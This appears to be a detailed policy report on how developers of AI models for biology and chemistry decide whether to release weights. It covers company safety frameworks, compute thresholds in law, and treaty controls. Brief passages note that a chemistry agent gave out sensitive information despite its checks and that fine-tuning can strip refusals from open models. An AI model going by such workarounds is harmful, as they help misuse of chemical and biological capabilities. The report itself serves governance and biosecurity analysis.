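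OpenAI had no product to protect when it announced GPT-2, but in 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 through a programming interface, and it never published the weights. It said that selling access would help pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that a hosted service would let it respond to misuse. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI released some open-weight language models in 2025, but not its leading ones.

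Companies have kept offering models as hosted services because this suits a business that sells a model's outputs, and most customers have no use for the weights. If a company published its weights, a competitor could host the same model at a lower price without having paid to train it. Keeping the weights private protects the company's revenue and also lets it watch for misuse at little extra cost. A company that mainly sells something else, such as chips or cloud computing, may instead gain from giving a model away if that leads people to buy more of its main product.

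A chat company protects its income by withholding its weights, but an academic group earns little or nothing when someone uses its model. It gains citations, collaborators and a reputation when other scientists build on the model. A hosted service can attract users, but it makes many kinds of adaptation difficult. The group also has to pay for the chips and for someone to maintain the service, often long after the grant has run out. If it posts the weights on Hugging Face instead, users pay to run the model themselves.

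### The cost of holding something back

Most journals and many funders expect open data and tools, so scientists who want to restrict a model for safety reasons have fewer places to publish. Carter and Butchello interviewed people who had set up or considered managed access for biological models, databases and similar resources. Several described negotiating with publishers over what they had to release in full.

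The exceptions at *Science* and *PLOS Biology* make restricted papers possible, and *Science* has published a study of DNA-order screening whose riskier material is available only through tiered access. But the author has to request an exception and persuade an editor that the risk is real, without an agreed method for measuring it. Carter and Butchello's interviewees mostly judged risk themselves, case by case, with little guidance. They suggested that a standard method would make these decisions easier to explain and defend.

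Smaller organizations also mentioned hosting costs and lawyers' fees for licence agreements, and someone has to check who the users are for as long as the model is available. The US national laboratories in the study were confident that they had the computers and staff for this, but a typical university group lacks them.

Career incentives also favor full publication. An academic at the University of Virginia who sits on promotion and tenure committees argues in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that Carter and Butchello overlook this. These committees reward papers, code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face, and most would not count a managed-access release as a meaningful contribution. This is one person's experience, but it fits how academic credit works, because a committee can easily see how often others have used an open model but has no comparable sign of harm that a restriction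 prevented. A journal could change its code policy with a single editorial decision, but promotion committees would probably be slower, since the academic says it took years to persuade them to credit even open-source software.

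## What promises and laws govern release?

Making a biological weapon is a crime, but no AI law in the United States or the European Union governs whether a university laboratory may publish the weights of a protein-design model. The laboratory's main guide is a voluntary statement that protein designers wrote for themselves in 2024. The companies that make the leading chat models have made longer and more specific promises, and a few laws now reinforce those promises.

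### The protein designers' commitments

The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, which developed the RFdiffusion models, held a summit in Seattle on 25 October 2023 on the responsible use of AI in protein design. According to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, academics, companies, funders and the White House science office attended, and the institute promised to help write voluntary guidelines. The organizers say they modeled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources (GeekWire, 2024).

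The guidelines appeared on 8 March 2024 as *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). More than 100 scientists signed at the start, and 186 had signed by April 2025. The signers include the institute's director, David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Patrick Hsu and Brian Hie, who helped lead the work on Evo 2. Nobody from DeepMind signed early, but two of its researchers had signed by April 2025, including Vinicius Zambaldi, who worked on AlphaProteo.

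The signatories start from openness. They accept limits on access only for AI systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks", and they warn against exaggerating risks as an excuse for secrecy. They also make ten commitments, of which these bear most directly on release and misuse:

- They will keep evaluating what their software can do, and will look for and reduce any meaningful risks. Suggested steps include testing a model before release and limiting its release if a risk can't be resolved.
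- They will report concerning research practices, such as someone's intention to use protein design for harm.
- They will buy synthetic DNA only from companies that can show they follow the industry's standard screening practices.
- They will review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings.

The signatories did not define a "meaningful" risk or name an authority to receive reports, and each may carry out the commitments in whatever way seems appropriate. A laboratory that discussed the risks for an afternoon and one that hired outside testers for three months could both claim to have kept the promise about evaluation. The promise about DNA is easier to check, because a laboratory's orders show which suppliers it used. It does not directly stop buyers who intend harm, since they would be unlikely to sign, but it rewards suppliers that screen.

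The organizers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the commitments. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* explains that the signatories signed as individuals, not on behalf of their universities or companies. If a signatory released a risky model without testing it, colleagues could complain, but nobody would be responsible for investigating.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned Asilomar's recommendations into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep their grants. Ian Haydon, who helped prepare the 2024 statement, said he expected close collaboration with funders and publishers to put it into practice. But funders' and journals' rules still mostly push scientists towards sharing.

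It is hard to tell whether the statement has changed anyone's behaviour. Few of the scientific models in Epoch AI's survey, which begins six months after the statement appeared, had a documented risk assessment. This doesn't show that signatories broke their commitments, because most of the models' developers never signed and many of the models have nothing to do with protein design. Evo 2, which did have a documented assessment, fits the commitments well, though its developers might have assessed it without them. A fairer test would compare the signatories' releases before and after March 2024.

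### The 2025 workshop

The signatories had promised regular meetings, and on 10 January 2025 scientists and policy specialists met in Washington for the Responsible Biodesign Workshop. Rosetta Commons, a community of laboratories that develops protein-modelling software, co-hosted the workshop and reported that about 40 people attended in person (Rosetta Commons, 2025). Its *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) lists four sessions, including one on carrying out the 2024 commitments and another on regulating the step from a digital design to a physical product.

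Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, published the recommended actions that June, addressed to scientists, policy specialists and funders. The actions fall under three headings:

- improving DNA screening so that it still works on AI-designed sequences;
- assessing the risks and benefits of what design tools can do;
- setting up lasting ways for scientists and policy specialists to talk to each other.

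None of these headings covers restricting model release. That fits the 2024 statement, whose signatories call DNA manufacturing a key checkpoint because a designed protein can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. If screening works well, a field can keep its models open at much lower risk. The assessments would also help with release decisions, because someone has to identify risks before developers can limit the "identified" ones.

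### The chat companies' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a company-wide safety framework. All three work in roughly the same way. The company describes a dangerous level of ability, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards when a model reaches or approaches that level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use weapons of a known kind. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. For the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections, which include filters against dangerous requests and access controls for trusted users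 who need exemptions from the filters.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also tracks biological and chemical abilities. A model counts as "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did (AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition). The next level, "Critical", includes models that help experts create highly dangerous new threats. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry at launch, even though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

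Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the main threshold if its help would let people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 the company added a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches either level, an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before general release. DeepMind may also publish the weights of such a model if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

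| | Who is bound | What triggers action | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein designers | Scientists who sign | A "meaningful" risk, undefined | The developers themselves | No procedure |
| Anthropic | The company | Help for people with basic training, or a substitute for scarce experts | Company leaders, with outside review in some cases | Internal investigation and reports to the board |
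| OpenAI | The company | Help for novices, or help for experts with new threats | An internal safety group and company leaders | The board can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | The company | Help for people with low to medium resources | Internal governance bodies | An annual review of whether the company followed the framework |

The companies' promises are more specific than the scientists', but each company mostly checks itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on each risk report. The company must get an outside review only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the published version leaves out important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A model that was dangerous only in biology would therefore need an outside review only if the Trust asked. GovAI's *Anthropic’s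 RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly argues that DeepMind has limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

A company can also change its framework. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. This is a reasonable worry, but the separation means that the strictest standards in the revised policy are recommendations rather than promises.

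A company can also do more than its framework requires. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay that also proposes principles for AI legislation (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had already written in its policy that it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances the policy didn't list. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume releases whenever it likes.

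### How existing models affect the decision

DeepMind may consider other companies' models when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, DeepMind's release probably adds little risk. Anthropic may use the same reasoning, but it must explain the comparison and, if the comparison is a major factor in the decision, get its board's approval. The protein designers also agreed to judge a new model against existing risks.

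This makes sense for any single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally good one is easy to get. But over many releases, it can raise the total risk. Suppose five laboratories each publish a design model slightly better than the last. Each can truthfully say that its model added little, even if the fifth is far more capable than anything available before the first. The problem is worse for open-weight models because nobody can recall them, so the standard of comparison only rises. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

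### Do the frameworks cover scientific models?

DeepMind is the most important case because it makes both kinds of model. Its framework covers "frontier" models, defined as having "significant generality" and abilities across a wide range of tasks. Their general reasoning and agentic abilities must also be close to or better than those of Google's other models. Gemini clearly qualifies. AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and AlphaProteo almost certainly do not, though the framework doesn't name them. DeepMind says it may check whether a less advanced model needs a full assessment, but doesn't promise to.

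DeepMind considers the risks of its scientific models in other ways, as it did with AlphaProteo. But it has published no threshold for these models, so outsiders can't tell what finding would lead it to withhold a future model.

Anthropic has no separate rule for scientific models. Its risk reports cover every model it has publicly deployed, so they would include a protein model if the company released one. OpenAI's definition of High refers to "the model", which could include a scientific one, and the wording easily covers GPT-Rosalind because it is a language model. A model that only returns DNA sequences would probably not reach High, since a novice wouldn't know what to do with them.

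The thresholds also suit chat models better. Sandbrink worried mainly about what design tools could do for experts, but DeepMind's threshold covers help to people with low to medium resources, so a tool that helps only a well-equipped laboratory might not meet it. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's higher threshold are closer to his concern. But Anthropic's requires a model that can help a team from design through to use, whereas a protein-design tool handles one step. A company could apply any of these thresholds to a scientific model and find that the model didn't reach it.

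### What the law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic covers its compliance with the law in a document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so breaking a promise in that policy is not automatically illegal.

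SB 53 applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation here is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Legislators use the total as a rough measure of how powerful a model is. Epoch AI puts the largest biology training runs at about 10^24. A common rule of thumb gives much the same answer for Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion DNA letters:

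6 × parameters × letters = 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

SB 53's threshold is about 50 times higher than that. The other main thresholds compare as follows:

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 | Covers a DNA model trained with 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Over 10^25, for general-purpose models | Law | No |
| European Commission's guide to which models are general-purpose | Over 10^23, and able to generate language, or images or video from text | Official guidance | Probably not |
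| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26, for general-purpose models | Law | No |
| US order of October 2023, main threshold | Over 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | No |
| US order of October 2023, biological threshold | Over 10^23, using mainly biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 | Yes |

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. If a model also poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it is a general-purpose model. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,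 whichever is higher.

Under the Act, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Evo 2's status is debatable. Bengio and colleagues count the more adaptable biological models as general-purpose AI, and Evo 2 can both score and write DNA from every domain of life. But the Commission's guidance lists producing language, images or video as a criterion, and Evo 2 produces DNA. The Act also exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research, so it would not cover many academic models even if they counted as general-purpose.

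The American order of October 2023 was the only rule in the table aimed at biology. President Biden signed it five days after the Seattle summit. It set a reporting threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" that was a thousand times lower than the threshold for other models. Developers above it had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The order did not forbid anyone to publish a model. It placed these duties on "companies", so it was unclear whether a university or a nonprofit had to report.

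President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. About a month later, the Arc Institute released Evo 2, whose training compute was roughly 20 times the order's threshold for biological models. The revocation made little practical difference to that release, since the institute is a nonprofit and published its own account of the model's risks. But the US government no longer requires developers to tell it when they are training a very large biology model.

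### Why a computing threshold can miss a capable scientific model

Samuel Curtis, a former biosecurity fellow at Rosetta Commons, asked about the order, "Is computing power an indicator of risk?" It is a fairly good one for chat models, because they learn from text on nearly every subject and more training tends to improve them at most things, including dangerous ones. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a high threshold also exempts everyone else from the paperwork.

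Scientific models can be very good at one task with much less training. Eight chips trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks. Even if each chip had run at 300 trillion operations a second throughout, the total would have been about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a tenth of the American biological threshold and less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Institute for Protein Design then fine-tuned RoseTTAFold to make the first RFdiffusion, which became one of the most widely used protein design tools. Neither model would have met any threshold in the table.

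A scientific model's training data can matter more to its risk than the amount of computing used to train it. Two genome models trained with the same amount of computing may pose quite different risks if only one was trained on the genomes of viruses that infect people. The 2023 order treated two such models identically. Its wording could also have excluded a model trained mainly on protein structures or small molecules, since neither is sequence data.

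Lowering the EU or California compute threshold would not bring narrow scientific models under either law, because both laws apply only to general-purpose models. A narrow model could use 10^27 operations in training and still not be covered. A much lower threshold for biology models alone would cover more of the risky ones, but also many small academic models that could do no harm. The laboratories that build these small models rarely have staff to handle compliance.

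Regulators could instead define the models by what they do. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute asked for advice on "chem-bio" models, which it described as models that help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological "sequences, structures, or functions". Rosetta Commons (2025) reported that members of its community had replied, drawing on a survey and two meetings with scientists. The institute's definition would include RFdiffusion, but it would also include a program that predicts how well a drug dissolves, so it is too broad for deciding which models need restrictions.

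A threshold based on dangerous abilities would identify risky models more accurately, but developers can measure abilities only after at least some training, and biology has few agreed tests. They can estimate the amount of computing before training starts. The old biological threshold was therefore a sensible way to get early notice of a few very large models without burdening other developers much, though it would have been a poor way to decide which models are safe to publish.

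### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

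The bills' effect on biology will depend on how the final texts define a covered model. If Congress copies California's approach and covers only general-purpose models above a very high computing threshold, the bills would leave nearly all scientific models alone. If it covers any model with dangerous biological abilities, the regulator would need tests for design tools and a way to find the laboratories that build them. Under the MONITOR Act's approach, a university group might then have to wait for approval before posting its weights. That would be a much bigger change for academic biology than for companies that already test their chat models before release.

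### The Genesis Mission

The US government can also set terms for models it helps to build. An executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up research, with biotechnology among its priorities. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a shared platform that gives researchers access to the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models for particular fields of science.

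Access to the platform is managed. The department must vet and authorize users, and outside partners must follow common rules on security and data as well as laws on classified information, privacy and exports. The department must also write policies on who owns and may license what partners develop. The order neither requires nor forbids releasing the resulting models as open-weight, so their release depends largely on those policies and on each partnership agreement.

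These terms apply to the platform, not to all federally funded science. A biologist who trains a protein model with an ordinary research grant, on her university's computers, can still publish the weights. If she needs the national laboratories' computers or restricted data, she may have to accept limits on what she can share. That gives the government some influence over the largest academic models, which few universities can afford to train alone, but almost none over small ones like RoseTTAFold. The mission's rules are also easier to undo than a law, because a later president could revoke the order, as happened to the 2023 order.

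## Do chemistry models follow the same norms?

Academic chemists release AI models in much the same way as biologists do, and drug companies keep most of theirs private. Chemists have written nothing like the protein designers' commitments, but they work under a stronger treaty than biologists do, with its own inspectors and lists of controlled chemicals. That treaty covers chemicals and what people do with them, but not the release of AI models.

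### Open tools and private measurements

Small-molecule design and protein engineering are the two largest categories in Epoch AI's survey. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes machine learning in chemistry as increasingly accessible to anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge. Openness matters most to laboratories that can't afford commercial software. *Stepping Up Medicinal Chemistry Capabilities in Sub-Saharan Africa* gives the example of Ersilia, a nonprofit that brings data-science tools to poorer regions. Ersilia worked with H3D, a drug-discovery centre in Cape Town, on models that predict whether a compound has drug-like properties.

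Many of these models learn from ChEMBL, a free database of drug-like molecules and their measured effects. It is roughly the equivalent of the Protein Data Bank for proteins. Epoch AI identified the training data of about 1,000 models and found that 69 were trained on ChEMBL and 159 on the Protein Data Bank.

Drug companies hold many more measurements that they never publish. Campbell and colleagues attribute this reluctance partly to the discovery that even a little information about a molecule can reveal its structure, which may be a company's most valuable secret. Some companies avoid this risk with federated learning, in which each trains a model on its own data and shares only the weights, which are then combined. This protects trade secrets but doesn't limit what the combined model can do.

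Chemists also have a particular reason to keep toxicity data open, since they mostly use it to protect patients. Campbell and colleagues warn that a safeguard that makes toxicity predictions less accurate could cause accidental harm.

### A drug company's warning

In 2020 the organizers of Spiez CONVERGENCE invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The Swiss government set up this conference series to examine how new science might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, tried misusing their own generative model. Within hours it had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

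The two men wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they decided not to narrow the results or test any of the molecules. But in March 2022 they published a warning in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against chemical weapons.

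The authors left out the details of their method but let the peer reviewers see them. Ekins recalls in the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more. After five months, the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the authors.

The paper went through more checks than most, but they all came after the experiment. At a 2025 workshop, Ekins said he had no training in dual use and had not assessed the risks and benefits. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," he said, according to the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025). People later contacted him for help with malicious uses, including designing chemical weapons, and he refused. He told the workshop that he would probably not have published if he had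 foreseen the consequences.

Withholding the method kept readers from using the paper as instructions, but they still learned that the idea worked. Withdrawing the paper afterwards might have made things worse. Steinn Sigurðsson, who helps run a large preprint server, told the same workshop that removing a paper can draw attention to it, so leaving it up is sometimes safer. The publicity also did some good. The authors briefed the White House, and Ekins spoke to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

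### The norms the authors proposed

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) lists researchers' recommendations that developers offer models through a public programming interface and share code and data only on request. The researchers also recommended better ethics training for students and a hotline for reporting people who try to develop toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. They suggested a waiting list so that developers could check users' credentials before giving them access to anything easily misused. For companies, they proposed a code of conduct covering staff training and security, as Hendrix reported at the time.

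These proposals resemble how companies release chat models, and they cite the early waiting list for GPT-3 as an example. But chemists don't seem to have adopted hosted access widely. Across all fields, Epoch AI found only about 45 models available solely through an interface. It doesn't break that figure down by field, but small-molecule design has more models than genetic modification, which has about 155. Even if all 45 were for small-molecule design, they would be a minority of that category.

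That isn't very surprising, given the cost of hosting. Similar software was also already openly available, according to the paper, so a determined user could have used that instead.

### A proposed molecule still has to be made

Several specialists thought the warning needed more context. Marc-Michael Blum, a chemist, replied in the same journal with "No chemical killer AI (yet)". *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) cites his point that it would be easier for an attacker to use an established weapon than to develop a new one. It also notes that a new toxic compound used as a weapon is still a chemical weapon under the treaty. Invernizzi, who co-wrote the original warning, also co-wrote this paper, so the two sides were not far apart. The original team answered Blum in a short letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use*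 (2022).

The Japan Times (2022) stressed that software only produces ideas, and that someone would still have to make and test the molecules. It added that AI had not yet proved good at inventing new kinds of drugs, so it was unlikely to invent new kinds of weapons. The second argument has weakened more than the first, because design models have improved a great deal since 2022.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that those programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed the technology would help. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University was more worried, because quickly generating so many candidates could still speed up the work.

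The disagreement is partly about which step holds an attacker back. Campbell and colleagues describe a chain from choosing a method of harm through design and manufacture to testing and use, with a barrier at each step. The experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that the design step could be quick and cheap, but not that the proposed molecules were as toxic as predicted, since nobody made any. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review, also makes this distinction. If manufacture is the main obstacle, restricting design models would prevent relatively little harm. The case for restriction becomes stronger if automated laboratories make the later steps easier.

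Campbell and colleagues aim their safeguards at individuals and small groups. They doubt that technical measures would stop a state, which could build its own datasets and models.

### What the developers of chemistry agents disclosed

Two teams faced similar decisions in 2023, when they connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and laboratory equipment. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) introduced the agent now called Coscientist, which planned and carried out chemical reactions. The paper also discussed the agent's safety and proposed measures against misuse.

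When *Nature* published the final version that December, the Coscientist team withheld the full code, data and prompts, citing safety concerns. They said they would release everything only once the United States had regulations for AI and its scientific uses. They published a simpler version of the system and let the peer reviewers try the full one. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026, so the condition has gone unmet for three years.

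The developers of the other agent, ChemCrow, knew about the earlier controversy. *ChemCrow* (2023) cites both the 2022 warning and an early version of the paper by Campbell and colleagues, whose co-author Andrew White also worked on ChemCrow. The team built safety checks into the agent and put a version with fewer tools on GitHub. Their stated reason for leaving tools out was restrictions on the use of outside services, not safety. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) found that ChemCrow could provide sensitive information despite its checks, and called for stricter safeguards.

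Two careful teams with similar systems therefore reached different decisions, and neither had a rule to follow. Members of both have since worked on safeguards. MacKnight and Gomes, for example, co-wrote *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), which proposes tests for the most dangerous abilities.

Later writing on chemistry language models has not settled who should decide about release. *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (2024) would leave dual-use risks to safety assessments at publication or to indirect regulation by scientists. It also says the field lacks reliable safety evaluations, so an editor would have little evidence for judging these risks. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that general safety scores for chatbots are not enough and points to ChemSafetyBench,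 which has more than 30,000 chemistry test items. It also recommends separating what an agent can suggest from what it may do, so that a language model could propose an experiment but other controls would determine whether the equipment runs it.

Some developers of chemistry models now adopt safeguards used in chat models. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, published the weights of its chemistry reasoning model, ether0, in 2025. FutureHouse said it had trained the model to refuse requests about chemicals on the two strictest lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it did not have to write its own list. Someone with the weights can remove such refusals by fine-tuning the model.

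### A stronger treaty, but no pledge

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces it by collecting declarations from governments and inspecting chemical sites. The older Biological Weapons Convention has no such inspectorate. Brackmann and colleagues noted in 2022 that it also lacked an effective process for reviewing new science, whereas the OPCW has a permanent Scientific Advisory Board.

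| | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| International inspectors | None | OPCW |
| Lists of substances in the treaty | None | Three schedules |
| Developers' commitments on AI | Protein designers' statement of 2024 | No close counterpart |
| Checks by suppliers | Many DNA makers screen orders and customers | Legal controls on listed chemicals, but no comparable screening system for custom-made molecules |

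The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them. They determine what governments must declare and what the OPCW, the treaty's implementing body, may inspect. Many countries also license exports of precursors. These controls apply however someone came up with the molecule, so they offer some protection even against users of a fully open model.

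*The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* argues that fixed schedules have proved too rigid as chemists create compounds with unfamiliar structures. The ban on chemical weapons is broader than the schedules because it covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. But it is much easier for a customs officer to check a shipment against a list than to judge what the buyer intends.

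Chemists have codes of ethics, including The Hague Ethical Guidelines, which the OPCW helped to develop. These promote responsible chemistry in general, whereas the protein designers made specific promises about testing models and choosing DNA suppliers. Companies that make molecules to order also have no close equivalent of DNA screening. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", the 2022 warning, describes this business as "poorly regulated", with few if any checks on new, extremely toxic compounds.

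### The OPCW turns to AI

In October 2024 the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI and the treaty. OPCW (2025) reports that it covered misuse but also stressed that all regions should be able to benefit from AI. A temporary working group then studied the subject throughout 2025. Its 15 members came from universities, industry and the Scientific Advisory Board, and they met in The Hague and Shanghai.

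The group published its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026. Half of its 16 recommendations concern the organization's own use of AI, such as processing governments' declarations and training inspectors. Several others bear on how developers share chemistry models:

- The OPCW should keep an up-to-date list of companies and open-source projects that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that don't verify users.
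- It should work with AI developers, chemists and journals to make them more aware of the treaty.
- It should develop a list of warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, to help national authorities recognize it.

The group suggests that vendors verify users' identity and purpose, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. It took some of these ideas from work on biological models, including the paper MacKnight and Gomes co-wrote. The group is an advisory body, so vendors can ignore its recommendations.

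Except for testing before release, these measures suit hosted services much better than open models, because developers of open models can't see who is using them. For open tools, the OPCW would have to rely mainly on persuading developers before they publish and, after publication, on the existing controls over chemicals.

The group also wants the OPCW to explore using AI to anticipate future chemical weapons, which would help inspectors know what to look for. The organization would then face a release decision much like Ekins's, since findings that help governments prepare could also help someone plan an attack.

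## Do the risks of scientific models justify restricting them?

The risks of most scientific models don't justify restricting them, because the models would give an attacker very little help. The serious disagreement is about a small group of models that might help someone create a dangerous virus. Many people who want governments to control that group would leave the rest open. They and their critics disagree about which models belong in the group, whether any exist yet, and whether restricting one would achieve much while others are available.

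### The case for open release

When a developer publishes a model, other scientists can use it for work the developer would never have done. Marc Güell runs a synthetic biology laboratory at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. He says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch* that his group regularly uses the DNA models Brian Hie's team developed. He hopes such tools will lead to treatments for genetic disorders and bacterial infections.

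Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, worry that talk of "dual use" makes policymakers concentrate on preventing harm and neglect benefits such as new antibiotics and treatments for extremely rare diseases. Companies often have too little reason to invest in these, but an academic group can work on a rare disease much more cheaply if it can download a good model and fine-tune it. But Lu and Lewis also suggest that governments develop standard safety tests, offer the testing centrally and then perhaps require developers to use it.

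Openness also lets outsiders check a model. Biologists objected to the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 mainly because they couldn't verify its accuracy, but the same argument applies to safety. A biosecurity researcher who suspects that a downloadable model has a dangerous ability can investigate without asking the developer.

Restrictions hurt researchers at poorer institutions more. In his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, called "responsible openness" essential for India and the Global South. He was writing about AI in general, but the point also applies to biology. A laboratory with its own copy of a model doesn't depend on a foreign company's prices or on approval from a reviewer who may not know its university.

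People who defend against disease need these models too. The National Academies committee on AI in the life sciences expected biological tools to improve disease surveillance and speed up the design of vaccines and antibodies, and it urged US agencies to fund this work. Bengio and colleagues think such uses are probably a key protection, given the limits of current safeguards. In an outbreak, many laboratories would want to start work immediately, and an open model would let them. Managed access could also work if governments arranged it in advance. The committee recommended a partnership between government and industry that could quickly give researchers AI tools and computing power in an emergency.

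Many tools also perform poorly on unfamiliar viruses. NTI reported in spring 2026 that large biological models still struggle to predict how mutations affect viruses and to handle cases very different from their training data. Some of Evo 2's weakness is deliberate, because its developers trained it without viruses that infect people, animals and plants. If a model is bad at the task an attacker needs, withholding it protects nobody and prevents other scientists from using it for the tasks it does well.

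Finally, as with new chemicals, someone still has to turn a design into something real by making the DNA, assembling it correctly and testing it in a suitable laboratory. In Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, engineers who work on vaccine manufacturing and health security point out that each of these stages is a chance to reduce the risk. Automation hasn't removed the need for skilled people. According to NTI's experts, automated laboratories can run particular procedures but can't handle the range of tasks a human researcher does.

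### The case for restricting a few models

At worst, a model could contribute to a pandemic that kills millions of people who had no say in the decision to publish it. For most models the chance of this is negligible. But if a few models could substantially help someone cause a pandemic, even a small probability might outweigh the convenience of downloading them, especially if legitimate researchers could still use them through a hosted service. The developer also can't correct a mistake by withdrawing the weights, because other people may already have copies.

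Existing rules mostly apply after the design stage. Filippa Lentzos, one of the scientists behind the 2022 warning about drug-discovery AI, notes that regulations already cover laboratory safety, genetic modification and work with dangerous pathogens. She told Pappas in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the difficulty is connecting these regulations to the new ability to design biology on a computer.

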